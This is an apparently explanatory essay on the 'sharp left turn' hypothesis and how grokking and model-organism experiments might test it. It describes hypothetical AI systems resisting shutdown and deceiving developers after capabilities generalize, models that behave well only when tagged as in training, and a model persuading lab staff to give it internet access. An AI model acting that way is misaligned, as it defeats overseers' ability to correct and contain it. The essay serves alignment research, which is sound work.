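# Narrow Skill Gains and General Capability Gains in Experiments on the Sharp Left Turn

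## What the sharp left turn predicts and why people want to reproduce it on a small scale

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system's abilities spread quickly to many fields outside its training, but whatever had made the system behave as its developers wanted does not spread with them. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers in the field distinguish capability from alignment. A *capability* is something the system can do, judged by its results on tasks. A chess player's capability is the strength of opponent they can beat, whether or not they enjoy the game or play it fairly. *Alignment* is the match between the system's aims and the aims its developers intended.

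The name "sharp left turn" dates from 2022, when Nate Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* that capabilities will generalize better than alignment. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group.

### Soares's prediction

To *generalize* is to perform well on problems unlike the ones in training. Soares guesses that some team will eventually build a system that generalizes far enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and does so well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. In this scenario, the system won't need to be trained for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the moon without evolution first selecting for good rocket engineers over many generations. As the system gains these abilities, its alignment turns out to have been shallow.

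The central analogy is with apes and humans. Natural selection works somewhat like a training process that selects for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, counting those it helps its relatives pass on. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. Those drives served fitness well, and apes could not have pursued it any other way, since they cannot reason about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but acquiring abstract reasoning did not make them eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. They invented contraception, and they still want good food for its own sake. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an older essay by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes creatures that eat only because they have reasoned that food helps them reproduce, and that give up candy once it stops helping. Full alignment with evolution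 would have looked like that.

Soares's evidence that the turn will be sharp also comes from the analogy. With machines, humans fly far faster and higher, and carry far more cargo, than any other animal, so the curves for those abilities rise abruptly when our species appears. This is a single example, though, and Soares declines to argue at length with people who interpret it differently. One commenter on the post objected that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any successful approach to alignment will exploit one of the differences. That objection seems right. The analogy shows that a training process can produce a capable mind with goals other than the one it selected for, but not how likely this is under modern training methods.

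Soares gives a more general argument for why capabilities should carry over when alignment does not. He calls good capabilities an "attractor well" because enough training pressure pulls a system towards the same general competence from many starting points. Very different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as a few laws of arithmetic explain countless facts about adding up apples. But this pull does not determine what the competence is used for. Soares calls that a free parameter, and he sees no comparably strong well that would pull it towards what the developers prefer.

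*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, quotes Yudkowsky explaining the same asymmetry in terms of feedback. Training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing corrects a wrong goal that happens to produce good behavior on every test the developers run.

Soares argues that the slide into the well also does damage of its own. Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, so a competent system has a reason to resist shutdown, and any habit of accepting shutdown that its developers trained into it becomes an obstacle to its goals. A reviewer of his post, in *Sharp Left Turn*, sketched how this might happen in a neural network. Early in training, the network is a loose bundle of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goals. A more coherent, goal-pursuing algorithm would score better,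 so training pushes the network towards one. But this process doesn't copy the bundle's goals into the new algorithm, which can score better even if its goals are quite different. The reviewer offers this as an intuition, without experimental evidence.

Soares illustrates the outcome with an invented company called OpenMind. It trains its systems in many games and simulations, and finds that simple training is enough to make them pursue objectives that the operators state in English. It trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for shutdown, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft, as practice for having little impact on the world. The systems learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and the team decides that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. Its training against persuading itself that bad situations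 are unlikely still works, which fits the theory, since that training taught it to think accurately. Its shutdown training stops working, and the system begins to avoid shutdown, using deception where that helps. Soares therefore expects good scores on moral questions before the turn, and counts them as little evidence either way.

A sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and the smarter AI then does the same. Soares treats that as one possible route. He points out that humans outstrip other animals even though they can hardly redesign their own brains. He has in mind something closer to intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous, which humans have and chimpanzees lack. Critics dispute that any such threshold still lies ahead for AI systems.

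### The prediction as a set of claims

The original post leaves a good deal open, and readers took it in different ways. Later in 2022 four researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke it into parts. Their version relies on the notion of a *domain*, a family of tasks that share content, format and required skills. Cooking is a domain in everyday life and so is gardening; for AI systems, competition mathematics and contract law are typical ones. The claims, as Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) state them in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, are these:

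- Claim 1: Capabilities generalize far. Some AI system achieves impressive things, and it also performs well in new domains that its training did not optimize for, with no tuning specific to them.
- Claim 1a (optional): Capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): They generalize in a discrete transition, as opposed to continuously.
- Claim 2: Alignment techniques that worked before fail during this transition, and developers need techniques of a qualitatively different kind.
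- Claim 3: Humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it. Either they fail to notice in time, or they notice and cannot make enough progress on alignment.

The argument includes Claim 1 because nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so a system that could do it must have got the ability by generalizing from other things. Claims 1a and 1b, if true, make the situation more dangerous because developers get less warning. But Krakovna and colleagues mark both as optional, and a system could in principle become dangerous one domain at a time over several years. Anyone who imitates the sharp left turn in a laboratory has to decide which of these claims the imitation is about.

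### Why build a small version

No one has observed a sharp left turn, and present-day systems may offer little to study. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Soares admits that people who doubt his view now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the advance evidence he expects has already come in. He says he might change his mind if systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but he cannot specify the thresholds and only hopes to recognize them when he sees them. An experiment could therefore help the debate.

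In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn argued that the danger depends on how capable models are when the first turn occurs. If it occurs in weak models, researchers can watch alignment fail while failure does little harm, and they get several attempts at fixing it. If it occurs only in strongly superhuman models, researchers will have had powerful, still aligned assistants to help them prepare. The dangerous case is a first turn near human level, which is too late for safe practice and too early for that kind of help. Jermyn therefore suggested training weak models under conditions likely to break their alignment, which would let researchers observe left turns directly and make the first case more likely.

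That proposal resembles what the field now calls a *model organism*, a term from biology, where researchers study mice and fruit flies to learn about human disease. A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers have built to show a failure that might one day pose an existential threat. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023) called for small, deliberate demonstrations of such failures. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses the term for language models that researchers fine-tune (train further on a limited set of examples) until they exhibit a specific behavior.

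In one set-up that Hubinger and colleagues proposed, every training conversation opens with a tag that marks it as training and an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them. The instructions also explain what the tag means. The model reasons on a private scratchpad, which the researchers remove before a second model scores the answer for being helpful, harmless and honest. Training on those scores rewards the model for ignoring the instruction to express hatred. Afterwards the researchers change the tag from "training" to "deployment" and check whether the hateful message comes back. If it does, they have a model that behaves well only in training, and they can try to repair it.

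The proposal acknowledges that this set-up is artificial and ranks demonstrations by how artificial they are. In the most artificial ones, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that the behavior is possible. Stronger evidence comes from misbehavior that emerges in conditions that favor it, then in ordinary training, and finally in training designed to prevent it. The less researchers have to steer the model, the more the result indicates how likely the failure is in practice. Researchers can use these demonstrations to study what causes a failure and which techniques remove it. The demonstrations also have a political use, since companies and governments are more likely to accept costly precautions if the evidence is hard to deny.

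An *analogue* of the sharp left turn is an experiment that reproduces some part of the turn in a present-day or toy system so that people can examine it. With a good analogue, a researcher could align a system, let its capabilities expand, and record which trained behaviors survive. They could also check for warning signs before the expansion and test whether a given alignment technique works better before or after it.

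Some people doubt this approach. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 restatement of the institute's position, holds that many of the alignment problems that matter for superintelligence do not naturally appear at lower, safe levels of capability. It compares the situation to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to test whether they would abuse real power. The word "naturally" leaves some room for model organisms, because they are failures that people produce on purpose. It is harder to tell whether such a failure has the same causes as the one people fear. Even the forum curator who recommended *Model Organisms of Misalignment* was skeptical that such models, at least in the early stages of the program, give strong evidence about what will happen outside experiments.

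### The jumps that are easy to produce

An analogue of the sharp left turn needs a rise in capability, which most model organisms don't include. The natural thing to look for is a *jump*, meaning a large gain in measured capability within a short stretch of training or between two successive versions of a system. A child who has wobbled on a bicycle for weeks and one afternoon rides steadily has made a jump.

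Sudden jumps in skill on a single task are easy to produce. A small network trained on one arithmetic operation can go abruptly from failing on new examples to solving nearly all of them, long after it has memorized its training examples. This effect is known as grokking. A language model can also improve a great deal on one benchmark (a fixed, scored set of test problems) after training on problems of the same type. Experiments like these take few resources, and the resulting curve looks much like the one people imagine for a sharp left turn. *Sharp Left Turn* gives the comparison some support by suggesting that the switch from a bundle of heuristics to a coherent agent might be akin to grokking.

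However, such experiments may by default produce only a *narrow gain*, an improvement limited to the trained task or tasks very like it. Someone who learns one piano piece by memorizing where the fingers go can play that piece but is no better at the next one. A *general gain* also appears in many domains outside the training, with no tuning for them. For example, a person who starts sleeping properly after months of insomnia gets better at work, driving and chess without practicing any of them.

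The sharp left turn is a prediction about general capability gains. A sudden jump on one task resembles Claim 1b, which is optional, but may have nothing to do with Claim 1, which the prediction requires. A narrow gain is also a poor test of the alignment half of the prediction. OpenMind's shutdown training failed because the system had moved far beyond the conditions in which the training worked. A model that has improved only at competition mathematics has not moved beyond such conditions, so if its behavior gets worse, the cause probably lies elsewhere.

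Narrow training can even reduce general capability. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small language models that other researchers had fine-tuned to follow a hidden rule when making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car. On a standard test of conversation quality, these models averaged 85.7% of the original model's score. When Wang and colleagues taught the same rules by training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the models recovered much of the lost performance. The damage therefore came largely from the original training method, and it can't be detected by measuring how often a model follows its rule. Wang and colleagues ask that a model organism show the target behavior, produce natural-looking output, and keep the general capabilities of the model it started from. An analogue of the sharp left turn would also need general capability to rise.

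Suppose two language models improve along identical curves on competition mathematics, from 20% to 80% during the same week of training. The first model's scores on contract law and medical diagnosis don't change, while the second model improves on both and on a dozen other domains. Only the second model has done anything like what Claim 1 describes, but an experimenter who tested nothing except mathematics could not tell the two apart.

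## Stating how much generality the prediction requires

Anyone who designs an analogue of the sharp left turn has to say in advance what result would count as one, and the word "general" is not precise enough for that. Suppose training on algebra also makes a model better at physics problems and at balancing company accounts. One researcher might call this a general gain, and another might reply that all three tasks are mostly arithmetic. They can settle this only if they agreed beforehand on what would count as a general gain.

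### Four requirements

The prediction contains four requirements about capability, and an experiment can meet or miss each of them separately.

- Breadth: The gain reaches many domains. A model that improves at algebra, geometry and number theory has not met this requirement, since all three belong to mathematics.
- Novelty: The training that caused the gain did not include those domains.
- Simultaneity: The gains in different domains arrive within the same short stretch of training.
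- Consequence: The new abilities matter for acting in the world. Skill at crossword puzzles would not count, but skill at bioengineering would.

The prediction requires both breadth and novelty. Claim 1 includes both, as does the Alignment Forum's short definition in *Sharp Left Turn*, in which capabilities generalize across many domains that are new to the system. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (a very abstract branch of mathematics) although evolution never selected for either.

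The astrophysics example also clarifies what novelty means. Every astrophysicist has studied the subject for years, but evolution did not provide that training. By the same standard, an AI system meets the novelty requirement if it teaches itself chemistry after its developers have finished training it, but not if they add chemistry problems to the training.

Simultaneity is optional. It is the content of Claim 1a, and the forum's definition leaves it out.

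The sources differ on whether the new abilities must be consequential. Soares's prediction requires that the new domains allow "significant reshaping of the world", as humans reshape it and chimpanzees don't. Claim 1 requires only impressive feats or high scores on some valuable measure. The power to reshape the world therefore seems essential to the threat but not to the process that might produce it. That power also depends only partly on overall ability. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Jermyn points out that two models with equal research ability could be unequally dangerous because one is better at dealing with people or at making robust plans. An experimenter who claims to have met Soares's requirement should name the abilities involved.

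### Yudkowsky's common core

Yudkowsky argues that capability gains will be broad in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. In point 22, he claims that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work. He credits this structure for the existence of general intelligence, rather than a large collection of unrelated special-purpose tricks, and for humans' ability to walk on the Moon. Like Soares, he sees no comparable core for alignment.

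In point 15, Yudkowsky wrote that fast capability gains seem likely and may break many of the conditions that alignment depends on, all at once. He describes the alignment failures as simultaneous, not the capability gains. Readers often take the point to add that capability gains are correlated, meaning that a system that improves in one domain tends to improve in others. The phrase about correlated gains comes from *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), in which eight members of the team gave their views on each point.

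The paraphrase is still a fair inference from point 22, since domains that draw on one core should improve when the core does. But correlated gains don't have to happen at the same time. A child who learns to read well will probably improve at both history and biology, but perhaps a year apart.

Both points were among the most controversial in the DeepMind team. One member mostly agreed that gains are correlated but called this a guess about the nature of intelligence. Another doubted that fast gains are likely but accepted that they would break alignment if they happened.

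To be relevant to Yudkowsky's version, an experiment must show gains in domains that have little in common and provide evidence that the gains share a cause. Scores alone are not enough, because a model that learned twenty skills from twenty separate sets of examples could get the same scores as a model whose core had improved. The experimenter can tell these apart by training on only one domain. They can also look for the part of the network that changed, remove it, and check whether the gains disappear in every domain.

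Finding no broad gains would be weak evidence against his prediction. He expects capabilities to generalize in systems that training has already turned into powerful optimizers, and a small network may never become one.

Yudkowsky's account of human history also affects when to test alignment. As he tells it, humans broke with genetic fitness during a burst of technology that included contraception. That burst came well after they became generally intelligent, and also well after they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff. An experimenter who tests alignment only at the moment when capabilities spread could therefore miss the failure, because the system may need time to discover what its new abilities allow.

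### Pope's objection about training data

The AI researcher Quintin Pope accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn, but thinks it happened for reasons that don't apply to AI. Pope writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that an animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that knowledge is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits only a slightly different mix of genes. Humans got around this by passing on knowledge through culture.

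Pope gives a rough estimate of how much this helped. If a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. So the leap came from removing a bottleneck and did not require human brains to suddenly become more general. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of training millions of learners and deleting what each has learned.

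On this account, the breadth of human abilities also came from culture. Each generation added to what the next could learn from, in more and more domains. Pope therefore sees no reason to expect sudden jumps in generality without matching additions to the training data. He thinks AI progress could still speed up sharply, because AI systems might contribute to AI research or find their own useful data. But he expects such gains to be less general than the sharp left turn implies, since it is hard for a system to master a new domain without data from it.

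The decisive requirement is therefore that the model improve in domains that are new to it. Pope would expect a model to improve in twelve domains after its developers add data from all twelve. An experiment bears on his version if the developers add data from one domain and the model improves in the other eleven. Even then, he could reply that the training only helped the model use what it had already learned, because a language model's earlier training data covers most subjects. A stricter experiment would test the model in domains absent from all of its training data.

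If Pope's argument against the sharp left turn is right, human history doesn't show that general jumps in capability are likely in AI, but it doesn't follow that they are unlikely. Answering that question requires measurements on AI systems, which Pope favors. He suggests picking a known alignment technique and a known capability advance at random, then checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. His lists of eight techniques and eleven advances allow 88 pairings. But many of the advances are engineering improvements, such as ways to train a model with less memory. If the techniques still worked after all of these advances, that would be encouraging about ordinary progress but only weakly relevant to a general jump.

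### Byrnes's open-ended learning

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope has described only part of what culture does. Progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them without limit. Pope concentrates on how people transmit ideas and says little about how they select and build on them.

Byrnes illustrates the rest with a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They come out with more and better mathematics than they had when they went in, without any new data, because they can judge which ideas make sense. People use the same kind of judgment in law, economics and military strategy. These fields have no equivalent of the checkmate detector that a chess program uses to determine whether it has won.

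Byrnes uses "sharp left turn" to mean the transition to AI that can do all of this by itself, in any domain. He wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not yet have the full set of ingredients to any significant degree. A person who notices that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, but a language model could correct one only within its context window (the text it can take into account at one time) or when its developers retrained it. He also noted that no AI had autonomously proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture. AI systems have since done so, but he treats mathematics as a special case because proof-checking software can supply the judgment from outside.

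People disagree about how soon the missing ingredients will arrive. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports opposite forecasts about continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. The writer Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a major bottleneck that would last for years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In July 2026, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) still described it as the next question for language models. Solving continual learning would supply the accumulation that Byrnes has in mind, but it would not necessarily supply the judgment.

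An experiment on this version has to show that the system keeps improving through its own activity, without new data or a redesign from its developers, and that the range of domains in which it improves keeps growing. Comparing scores before and after training isn't enough to show this. Some of the domains must also lack an automatic checker. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved through its own activity, but only in board games, which have a perfect automatic checker. Whether the domains improve at the same time matters less in this version. Byrnes bets that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run, and he mentions a couple of years as a possible length.

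### The "too weak or too dangerous" objection

One objection to every design so far is that no safe experiment can qualify as a test of the sharp left turn. According to this objection, a system past the real threshold of generality is too dangerous to experiment on, while a system below it is safe to study but is not an analogue, because it lacks the level of generality that makes the sharp left turn happen.

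This is based on MIRI's argument, which Yudkowsky made in points 13 and 14, that many alignment problems don't appear at safe levels of capability. The clearest example is a system with a real option to overpower its developers, which it will seriously consider only once it expects to succeed. Researchers can simulate something similar in a toy setting and train the system not to do it, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce local patches that a superintelligence would almost certainly break through. MIRI concluded in 2025 that developers will have to solve many alignment problems on the first critical try.

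Yudkowsky grants that early demonstrations help to the extent that researchers foresee later problems, manage to produce them early, and find solutions in the laboratory that carry over. Point 14 was among those the DeepMind team agreed with most, but some members were more hopeful than Yudkowsky. One called the point misleading because researchers can create analogous examples before the first critical try. Another thought that people could usefully study such problems in safe domains.

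The objection also assumes that the turn does not come before systems become dangerous. That may be false, because the turn would come first in the weak-model case that Jermyn hopes for.

Even if Jermyn's hopeful order is wrong, one can reply that generality is always relative to some set of tasks. A *closed task world* is an artificial set of tasks that the experimenter has specified in full. Suppose it contains forty families of puzzles about sorting, trading and building with invented objects. The experimenter trains a small network on three of the families, and for a long time it can solve only those. Then, with further training on the same three, it becomes able to solve thirty-five. This gain is very general relative to the network's world, but the network is harmless because nothing in its training involved computers or people.

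This kind of safety depends more on the system's ignorance than on containment. In the comments on Jermyn's post, one reader argued that researchers could contain even human-level agents in a simulation if the agents lacked the concepts of a laboratory and the internet. Jermyn expected advanced systems to learn from huge collections of modern text, which could teach them to program computers and manipulate people. His best guess was that containment would fail when a model persuaded someone in the laboratory to give it internet access. The reader agreed that a model trained on the internet could be very hard to contain. A closed task world avoids this problem by keeping the system both small and ignorant, but the experimenter then can't start from an ordinary language model.

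The reply has significant limits. If one core skill opens up thirty-two more families of puzzles, it does so because the experimenter wrote rules that allow it, so the result can't show that physics, bioengineering and psychology share a core in the same way. The experiment can only imitate the consequence requirement, because the network may gain more control over its puzzle world but has no real developers to deceive. The network can also exhaust a world of forty families, whereas Byrnes expects each round of learning to open up options that nobody had listed. For that reason he doubts that any testing before deployment can give high confidence.

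Researchers can still use a closed world to test whether alignment training spreads with capabilities if those capabilities spread through a shared core. Yudkowsky gives a small example in point 24, in which a system that has learned the common core of arithmetic from many problems is trained to answer, as a special case, that 222 plus 222 is 555. He thinks the exception might hold within its training distribution but would very likely break on new problems far outside it. Researchers can test predictions like this one as often as they wish, but they would need separate evidence that the results also hold for larger systems.

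### Three grades of claim

Which requirements an experiment meets determines how much its authors can claim.

The most modest claim is that an experiment provides evidence about one mechanism. An experiment can support this claim without meeting any of the four requirements, but it must isolate a process that might play a part in a sharp left turn, such as a network's switch from memorized answers to a rule, and show how that process works. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* (2026) is suitably modest in its wording. It describes its construction as deliberately simple and perhaps unlike natural failures, and offers the resulting model organisms as existence proofs that a model can succeed in training and still generalize badly.

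A partial analogue in a closed task world must fully meet the breadth and novelty requirements relative to that world. The experimenter has a complete list of the task families, so they can test every one rather than a selection. They should report how close together the gains occurred, but the gains have to be simultaneous only if the experiment is meant to reproduce Claim 1a. The new abilities should also give the system options it did not have during alignment training, because otherwise the capability gain would not make alignment harder to maintain.

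A full analogue across open domains has to show breadth and novelty in real subjects, such as law, medicine and engineering. There is no complete list of such subjects, so a sample has to represent the rest. Some of the gains must be in abilities that people use to change the world. Byrnes's version needs an experiment at this level, because a finite list of puzzles can't reproduce learning without limit.

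The danger objection matters most here, but broad gains don't have to be large. A small language model could improve across dozens of real subjects and still be far weaker than systems already in public use. Experiments on such a model would be a reasonable place to start, though they wouldn't show whether alignment fails in the same way when the gains carry a system past human ability.

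## What a jump on a single algorithmic task can show

The term "grokking" comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in tables that resemble a multiplication table. Each table covers one operation on pairs of numbers. The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Most of the tables used 97 numbers instead of 12. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. The researchers trained it on a random share of the entries and tested it on the rest.

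In the best-known run, a network learned division from half of the table. It got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The rise took up most of the run, though it looks sudden on a graph with a logarithmic time axis.

Power and colleagues chose the conditions of that run to emphasize the delay. They left out weight decay, which steadily pushes connection strengths towards zero and helps networks generalize from less data. The long delay also depends on scarce data. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out examples tended to rise together. For one operation, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data made generalization take 40 to 50% longer. On another operation, x³ + xy²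 + y, the network never generalized, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

### How the network adds

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and generalized after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Once trained, it turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

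The method is easiest to follow on a 12-hour clock. To compute 9 + 5, the network would do the following:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Each hour is worth 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are 0 and −1 for 270°, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 150°.
2. Combine the angles with two identities from school trigonometry. The first is cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The second is sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B, which gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These values belong to 60°, the position of 2 o'clock. The wrapping around happens by itself, because 420° and 60° are the same direction.
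3. Score every possible answer C by cos(A + B − C), which is largest when C points in the same direction as the sum. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
4. Repeat with a different angle per hour and add up the scores. At 150° per hour, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The combined score is 2 for the right answer and 0 for its neighbors. The closest rivals are now 12 and 4, with a score of 1.

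The real network used five angles per number, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. Deleting any one of these from the network's output significantly raised its loss (the error score that training reduces), while deleting everything else lowered the loss by 70%. The five frequencies therefore account for the network's skill.

### Gradual progress behind a sudden leap

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined *excluded loss* as the loss on the training examples after the key frequencies are deleted from the output. The deletion does little harm to a network that relies on memorized answers but a lot to one that relies on the trigonometric circuit. If excluded loss rises while the network still gets its training examples right, the network is shifting from memorized answers to the circuit.

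Training had three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized its examples and did not use the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, excluded loss rose smoothly while ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and test examples, so the circuit was already forming. Test loss dropped suddenly only in the last phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. The circuit did the same job with smaller weights, so the memorized answers added to the weight penalty without improving predictions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which interferes with the general one until the two become competitive.

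Nanda and colleagues note that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar build-up with a measure that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. On three algorithmic tasks, the researchers tracked how robustly the network's internal representations of different answers could be separated. Roughly 5 to 50% of the total improvement in this measure on test examples came before test accuracy began to climb.

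When an experiment compares a network before and after its jump in accuracy, a copy saved just before the jump may already contain most of the new mechanism. The experimenter should therefore choose the "before" copy by examining the network's internals. The choice of score can also make steady progress look abrupt, which is a bigger problem for benchmarks than for a single algorithmic task.

### How sharp and how reliable the jump is

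Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like the freezing of water. A steep curve from one network is weak evidence for this, because physicists identify phase transitions by how they change as a system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore repeated the addition experiment with 13 table sizes and 10 training fractions, running each combination with 50 random seeds, which set the network's starting state and other chance details of training. At the end of each run, they measured how strongly the network's internal activity was concentrated in a few directions, a sign that it had learned a structured solution.

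The change from diffuse to concentrated activity became steeper in larger tables, and it happened when the network trained on about the same share of the table, roughly 39% (42% in a denser follow-up). Results varied most from seed to seed near that boundary. This variation keeps growing with system size in a true transition but levels off in a gradual change. Continued growth fitted the data better, by 11.4 points on a standard scale for comparing statistical models and by 16.8 in the follow-up. Bi and colleagues could not determine which type of transition it is, and they compared continued growth with only one simple form of leveling off.

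This gives some support to the optional Claim 1b, that generality can arrive in a discrete transition. But Bi and colleagues varied the share of data, not the time spent training. A slightly larger share of the table can determine whether a network ends up with the general solution, which is compatible with the solution forming gradually within a single run, as Nanda and colleagues saw.

Grokking also has a weight decay threshold. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 280 networks on modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using two network sizes, seven strengths of weight decay and five seeds each. At the weakest setting 7 of 40 networks grokked, and at the strongest all 40 did. Subtraction was the hardest operation, with a success rate of 49% compared with about 70% for the other three. The results show that grokking is not specific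 to addition, but each network learned only one operation, so they don't test whether skill transfers between operations.

A single run can be misleading. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on addition with ten digits, using 300 seeds. Ootani then repeated every run on four CPU threads instead of one, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. This changed whether the model grokked for 49 of the 300 seeds, but the total that grokked rose only from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed the outcome for 19 of 100 seeds, and the total went from 86 to 85.

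Ootani's early single runs had suggested that graphics processors suppress grokking and that the network could not learn one harder task. The first effect disappeared in the paired comparison. On the harder task, none of ten runs succeeded with about 8% of the possible examples, but all five succeeded with 40%, so the apparent limit on the network's capability was due to a shortage of data. These tiny networks generalized soon after memorizing, so the exact flip rates may not apply to runs with a long delay. Even so, a report that alignment survived or failed in a single jump shows very little.

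A grokked skill can also disappear. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained one network to classify handwritten digits and another to do modular addition, continuing far beyond the usual stopping point, for up to ten million steps. In both, test accuracy eventually collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. Verma found that this depends on the seed, as 16 of 20 addition networks kept their skill for 20,000 epochs. An alignment experiment should therefore measure capability again each time it measures behavior. Otherwise, a change in behavior caused by the collapse could be mistaken for an effect of the original gain.

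The result on digits needs particular caution, because a curve shaped like grokking can come from a poor training recipe. Chou and colleagues examined an earlier experiment of this type, in which researchers had enlarged the network's starting weights more than fourfold and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. The network's accuracy on new images rose late and ended at around 80%, although an older and simpler method reaches nearly 98%. Its internal representations got worse during the delay, and the delay disappeared under standard training.

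### The best case for relevance

Grokking is most relevant to the sharp left turn as an example of one mechanism replacing another inside a network. Mikhail Samin's review in *Sharp Left Turn* compares grokking to a coherent agent replacing a bundle of heuristics. Samin expects the agent to store its goals differently from the heuristics. Training would favor the agent because it performs better, and nothing would transfer the old goals to it. This is a conjecture, and Samin admits to not having worked on the problem.

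During training, the addition network eventually replaces its memorized answers with a trigonometric circuit. The two solutions agree on every training example and differ only on other pairs. Training doesn't favor the circuit for preserving anything from the memorized solution, so if that solution had supported some other trained behavior, the behavior might have been lost.

An experimenter could test this directly by training a network on addition. While the network is still memorizing, the experimenter also teaches it to answer "decline" whenever a marker appears beside the numbers, then removes the marked examples and continues training until the network groks. Excluded loss shows when the circuit takes over. The experimenter then tests the network on marked pairs, both new and from the training set, to see whether it still declines and whether declining generalizes as far as addition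 does.

This experiment needs a control because weight decay can gradually remove any behavior that training no longer reinforces. A second network could train for equally long on a table of random answers, which it can memorize but never generalize from. If both networks stop declining at the same time, forgetting explains the result. If only the grokking network stops, and it does so as its circuit takes over, the replacement of the mechanism is the likelier cause. With enough seeds, this would be evidence about whether a trained disposition survives such a replacement. The experiment would still differ greatly from Samin's scenario, because a habit of printing one symbol is not a goal and the network can use its new skill only to fill in the table.

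### Unseen examples and unseen tasks

When a network groks, it generalizes to *unseen examples*, which are new pairs of numbers combined by the operation it trained on. The sharp left turn requires generalization to *unseen tasks*, where the operation itself is new. A network's accuracy on new addition problems can go from 1% to 100% while it remains unable to subtract. Some circuits, such as the induction heads in language models, serve many tasks, but the trigonometric circuit formed in a network trained only on addition.

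Grokking one operation could still make others easier to learn. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) calls the transferability of grokked transformers "largely underexplored", but several experiments bear on it. The most extensive is in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues trained a small transformer until it grokked one operation, then transplanted either its *embedding* or its *processing layers* into a new network. The embedding turns each number into an internal code, and the processing layers combine those codes. They froze the transplanted part and trained the rest of the network on another operation.

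For transplants from addition, the table shows the smallest share of the data with which the new network grokked. "Never" means it did not grok at any share tested.

| New operation | No transplant | Addition's embedding | Addition's processing layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| ab + b | 50% | never | 30% |
| a² − b | 40% | 40% | 30% |
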